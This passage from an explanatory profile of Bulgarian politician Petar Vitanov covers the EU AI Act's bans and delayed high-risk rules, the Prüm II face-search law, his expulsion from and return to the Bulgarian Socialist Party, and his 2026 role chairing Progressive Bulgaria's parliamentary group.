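The bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. That month the Commission published guidelines, which aren't binding but explain how it interprets the bans. They treat forecasts about places as generally outside the ban on predictive policing, a question the 2021 resolution had left open. Police can therefore use software to predict where burglaries will happen, as long as they don't turn the forecast into a risk score for particular people. Under the guidelines, targeted scraping can also be allowed, such as collecting pictures of one wanted person.

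The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law. The rules would then apply by 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses that the Act lists by name, including policing and border control.

Parliament's two lead committees backed a delay by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*. The full Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026 and sent the file back to the committees for negotiations with the governments, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). That vote set Parliament's negotiating position but did not fix the final dates.

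A delay affects some of Vitanov's demands much more than others. It leaves the bans on scoring and scraping in place, but postpones the authorisation rule for recordings, the rules for lie detectors and most of the impact assessments. The original Act already gave more time to AI components in the EU's own large databases, such as ETIAS, the traveller screening system Vitanov had worked on. They had until the end of 2030 to comply if they were in use early enough.

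### Prüm II: sharing faces between police forces

While Parliament was negotiating the AI Act, the EU was making it easier for police to search one another's face databases. The law, Prüm II, expands an older system for comparing DNA, fingerprints and vehicle data. Police in one country can send a picture of an unidentified suspect to other countries' databases and get back possible matches, which they then have to check.

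The Commission proposed Prüm II in December 2021, two months after Parliament had called for its moratorium. The law is hard to reconcile with that demand, since the moratorium would have stopped comparisons of a suspect's picture with stored faces. Parliament nevertheless approved it in February 2024.

Prüm II is not a good test of Vitanov's own position, because Parltrack's list of his shadow reports doesn't include it. He was shadow rapporteur on its companion, the directive on police information exchange. Parltrack's *Activities of Petar VITANOV related to 2021/0411(COD)* lists 20 amendments by him to that directive, including one to a passage on data protection. But the directive doesn't set up the face searches, so these amendments don't show whether he would have accepted Prüm II.

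## What has he done since breaking with the Socialist leadership?

For most of his time working on AI in Brussels, Vitanov was in conflict with Kornelia Ninova, the leader of his party in Bulgaria. He lost his party membership because of the quarrel, which eventually led him to join Rumen Radev's camp.

The break became visible in the summer of 2021. The Socialists did badly in the July parliamentary election, and Vitanov said no one in the party could be satisfied. He wanted the party to work more closely with Radev, then president, and with the caretaker government Radev had appointed. Radev had won the presidency in 2016 with the party's support, but he and Ninova had since fallen out.

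That November Radev faced a run-off for a second term. When Ninova implied that the party shouldn't back him, Vitanov and five other Bulgarian MEPs signed a declaration calling on voters to mobilise for him. Vitanov then joined 64 other members of the party's national council in asking for a congress before Christmas instead of in late January.

They didn't get the early date or the result they wanted from the congress. On 22 January 2022 the delegates voted 415 to 164, with 20 abstentions, to reject Ninova's resignation, according to BTA's *Bulgarian Socialist Party Congress Rejects Korneliya Ninova's Resignation*. She blamed the party's election losses on the pandemic and the use of voting machines, but accepted that there were also subjective factors.

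Vitanov thought the party's message was a large part of the problem. Before the congress, he accused Ninova of spreading anti-European, nationalist and anti-vaccine messages, which he said were creating future voters for the far-right party Vazrazhdane. He wanted the Socialists to talk more about income inequality.

Vitanov and Ninova were probably closer on Ukraine than their quarrel suggests. Vitanov voted for sanctions on Russia after the 2022 invasion but opposed sending weapons. That November he voted against the resolution calling Russia a sponsor of terrorism, because he thought it would rule out negotiations. Ninova later alleged that he had voted to send lethal aid, and he said she had made this up.

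In October 2022, after another poor election result, Vitanov signed a joint call for Ninova's resignation with Sergei Stanishev and Elena Yoncheva. Stanishev was Ninova's old rival, and she had backed Yoncheva against him in 2019.

### The expulsion

At another party congress on 11 February 2023, Vitanov proposed starting with a vote on removing Ninova. According to Novinite's *The Bulgarian Socialist Party wants to Hold a Referendum on Gender Ideology* (2023), he listed what the party blamed for its failures, including inflation, the president and the voting machines, and asked, "How long will we refuse to bear the blame".

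The delegates kept Ninova by 537 votes to 221. Vitanov accused the leadership of manipulating the vote and walked out with about 200 others. After they left, the congress voted 490 to 82, with 28 abstentions, to expel 13 of them, including Vitanov.

The 13 were officially accused of failing to follow the party line, the party's constitution and public morals. The charge about the party line is easy to understand, because Ninova had won clear majorities at two congresses in just over a year and her opponents had kept publicly demanding her resignation. A party leader could reasonably see that as a refusal to accept the members' decision.

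The expulsion's connection to public morals is less clear. Vitanov said the party had expelled him for criticising its direction, called the decision political repression and promised to challenge it in court. The same congress also confirmed the expulsion of another critic, Kiril Dobrev, although a court had found it illegal.

The congress's vote to start a national referendum on "gender ideology" in schools also gave some support to his complaint about the party's message. The referendum's backers said they were protecting children, the family and Christian values. Vitanov belonged to the European Parliament's intergroup on LGBT rights, so the dispute was about policy as well as who should lead the party.

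The election results support his view that the party was in trouble. It won 27.19% of the vote and 80 seats in 2017, Ninova's first parliamentary election as leader, but only about 7% in June 2024, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgarian Socialist Party expels former leader Ninova* (2024). The results don't show whether the party would have done better under his approach, and Ninova may have been right that some causes of the decline were outside her control.

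### What changed in Brussels

The expulsion changed very little about his work as an MEP. A national party can expel an MEP but can't take away the seat, and Vitanov stayed in the Socialists and Democrats group. Within a week of the congress, it was clear that he would also remain head of the Bulgarian Socialist delegation. Green Transition lists him in that role until 2024.

This left the Bulgarian Socialists in Brussels with a leader who wasn't a member of the Bulgarian Socialist Party. It probably helped that he, Yoncheva and Stanishev, three of the delegation's five members, had all asked Ninova to resign.

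He also kept his role on the AI Act. He was expelled four months before the European Parliament adopted its position on the law, and he still spoke for his group in the final debate in March 2024.

In February 2023 he also said he would apply to join Germany's Social Democratic Party (SPD), which belonged to the same European group as the Bulgarian Socialists. On 8 March the Bulgarian daily 24 Chasa reported that he had become a member. He had met SPD politicians in Berlin the previous spring, and said then that the Bulgarian party had fallen out of the European progressive family. SPD membership gave him a place in that family but no way to win a seat in Bulgaria.

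### Back into the party, then out again

Vitanov's next political project began in September 2023, when he joined a committee that wanted a referendum on keeping 3 March as Bulgaria's national day. The date marks the country's liberation from Ottoman rule. The Bulgarian press described several of the committee's members as close to Radev and wondered whether a party would follow.

Vitanov denied that the committee was meant to become a party. By December he was saying that President Radev should found one, while still denying that the committee had any link to him. The committee then decided not to submit the signatures it had collected because, Vitanov said, it had already achieved its goal. His denials may have been true at the time, but he clearly liked the idea of a Radev party more than two years before he joined one.

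In April 2024 he announced that he wouldn't stand for the European Parliament again, and his term ended that July. By then Ninova had resigned as party leader after the June election. In August the interim leadership restored Vitanov's membership and his place on the national council.

Three weeks later the council expelled Ninova by 105 votes to 16, with 4 abstentions, according to BNR's *Bulgarian Socialist Party expels former leader Kornelia Ninova* (2024). She had authorised two allies to register the party for the October election, while the interim leadership insisted that its temporary chairman, Atanas Zafirov, should do it.

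Vitanov opposed the expulsion of Ninova, who had become a party critic, because he thought it would divide the party further. He still criticized her in the same interview, comparing her passage through the Bulgarian left to El Niño. He had also objected when the party expelled critics in 2023.

He soon fell out with the new leadership as well. He complained that the party's list for the October 2024 election lacked experienced Socialists and included people with alleged links to Delyan Peevski, a politician and businessman whom the United States had sanctioned for corruption. In January 2025 the party entered a government led by Rosen Zhelyazkov of the centre-right GERB, a move Vitanov also opposed.

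In April 2023 Vitanov had accused Ninova's leadership of secretly wanting to support a right-wing government, and warned that it would destroy the party, though Ninova had publicly ruled out a coalition with GERB two months earlier. Her successors, who had let Vitanov back in, eventually made the deal.

He had little chance of reversing the party's course from inside, because both candidates in the run-off for permanent chairman were already serving in the government he opposed. Zafirov was deputy prime minister and Borislav Gutsanov was labour minister. Zafirov won by 422 votes to 365 on 16 February 2025, according to BTA's *Atanas Zafirov Elected Bulgarian Socialist Party Chair* (2025).

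The party had changed leaders again by early 2026. Its new chairman, Krum Zarkov, was close to Vitanov and had also opposed Ninova, according to Fakti.bg. Vitanov left the party anyway. He appeared with Radev's new coalition, Progressive Bulgaria, when it registered for the April election, and said Radev would talk afterwards to all parties outside the "status quo".

### Chairman of the governing group

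Progressive Bulgaria won 131 of the 240 seats on 19 April 2026, enough to govern without a coalition partner, and Radev became prime minister. Vitanov won a seat in Pernik, a region just west of Sofia, and became chairman of the party's parliamentary group on 30 April, when the new parliament opened. He still held the post in late November.

The post is in parliament, not the government. The chairman speaks for the group, negotiates with other parties and helps keep its members voting together. He also sits with the speaker and the other group leaders on the council that discusses parliament's programme. In a group this large, much of the job is securing votes for the government's plans.

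He is also one of the majority's more visible figures. Mediapool's *Кой какво има от "Прогресивна България"* reported in August that most of the 131 members were still practically unknown to the public, and that the group chose more experienced people to talk to the media.

Some of his claims are hard to check. In July, about two months after the new government took office, he said that lobbying in parliament had ended and that Peevski and Boyko Borissov, the GERB leader, were almost on the scrapheap, according to Mediapool's *Петър Витанов*. Two months is very little time to establish that lobbying has ended, especially for someone who had complained about heavy corporate lobbying over the AI Act.

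He was more modest on 31 July, when he presented the budget, judicial reform and money from the EU's recovery plan as the main results so far in a declaration to parliament (Ангелов 2026, *Петър Витанов отчете първите изпълнени обещания на властта*). He also admitted that the majority had made mistakes, according to Mediapool's *ПБ*.

His plans for the autumn were mostly about public money. He wanted to change the law on mining concessions because, he argued, mining companies paid the state much less in Bulgaria than elsewhere in Europe. He also promised measures against abuses in health care and smaller, lower-paid boards for state companies, according to News.bg's *Петър Витанов разказа какви промени подхваща "Прогресивна България" наесен* (2026).

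The most important item was the Supreme Judicial Council, which appoints and disciplines judges and prosecutors and selects the chief prosecutor. Its 25 members serve five-year terms. Parliament elects 11 of them, but earlier parliaments had failed to agree on names, and the old council stayed on for about four years after its term ended.

Parliament finally chose its members in November 2026. Their election required two-thirds of all MPs, or 160 votes, so Progressive Bulgaria needed at least 29 from other MPs. Vitanov called the result a historic achievement and said some parties had supported it on their own initiative, without a deal, according to Cross.bg's *Петър Витанов* (2026).

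He also said the days of an overly political council were over. The two-thirds rule partly supports his claim, since no single party could fill the seats alone. But parties can reach two-thirds by dividing the seats among themselves, so the choice of chief prosecutor will be a better test. Asked about speculation that the interior minister, Ivan Demerdzhiev, might get the job, Vitanov said the council was more likely to look within the legal profession.

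Outside parliament, he sat on the committee that nominated Iliana Iotova for president, and after her victory he said the government could work more calmly, according to Mediapool's *Петър Витанов* (2026). His position on Ukraine has hardly changed since 2022. In November he said that blocking a new EU loan for Kyiv had never been Bulgaria's official position, and suggested that countries unwilling to pay for weapons could fund helmets and bandages.

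### AI since 2024

Vitanov is not known to have commented publicly on AI, facial recognition or police surveillance since he left the European Parliament in July 2024. He may have made a remark that got no coverage, but AI wasn't among the main results he presented in July 2026 or the plans he described in August.

Vitanov had previously discussed AI in the Bulgarian press as well as in Brussels. In February 2022 he told 24 Chasa that the benefits of AI were beyond dispute but that it was important to protect human rights. He is silent on the subject now because his current job is about other things, and a group chairman usually speaks about whatever the government is trying to pass.

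Most of the AI Act applies directly, but it still leaves Bulgaria's parliament some choices. Each country had to name the authorities that supervise it and set penalties by 2 August 2025. Vitanov returned to parliament after that deadline, and he doesn't seem to have played any public part in the work since.

The choice facing Bulgaria that is closest to his European Parliament report is whether to let police use live facial recognition in public spaces. Allowing it would require a national law, and Bulgaria doesn't appear to have passed one. It's hard to be sure, because a short amendment to the law on the police could be enough and might attract little attention.

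Without such a law, the ban applies in Bulgaria with no exceptions for the police, which is what Vitanov asked for in his 2022 amendments. He wouldn't deserve much credit for that, because it requires no action from parliament. But if the government ever proposes a law to use the exceptions, his group could pass or block it without help from any other party, because an ordinary law needs only a simple majority.
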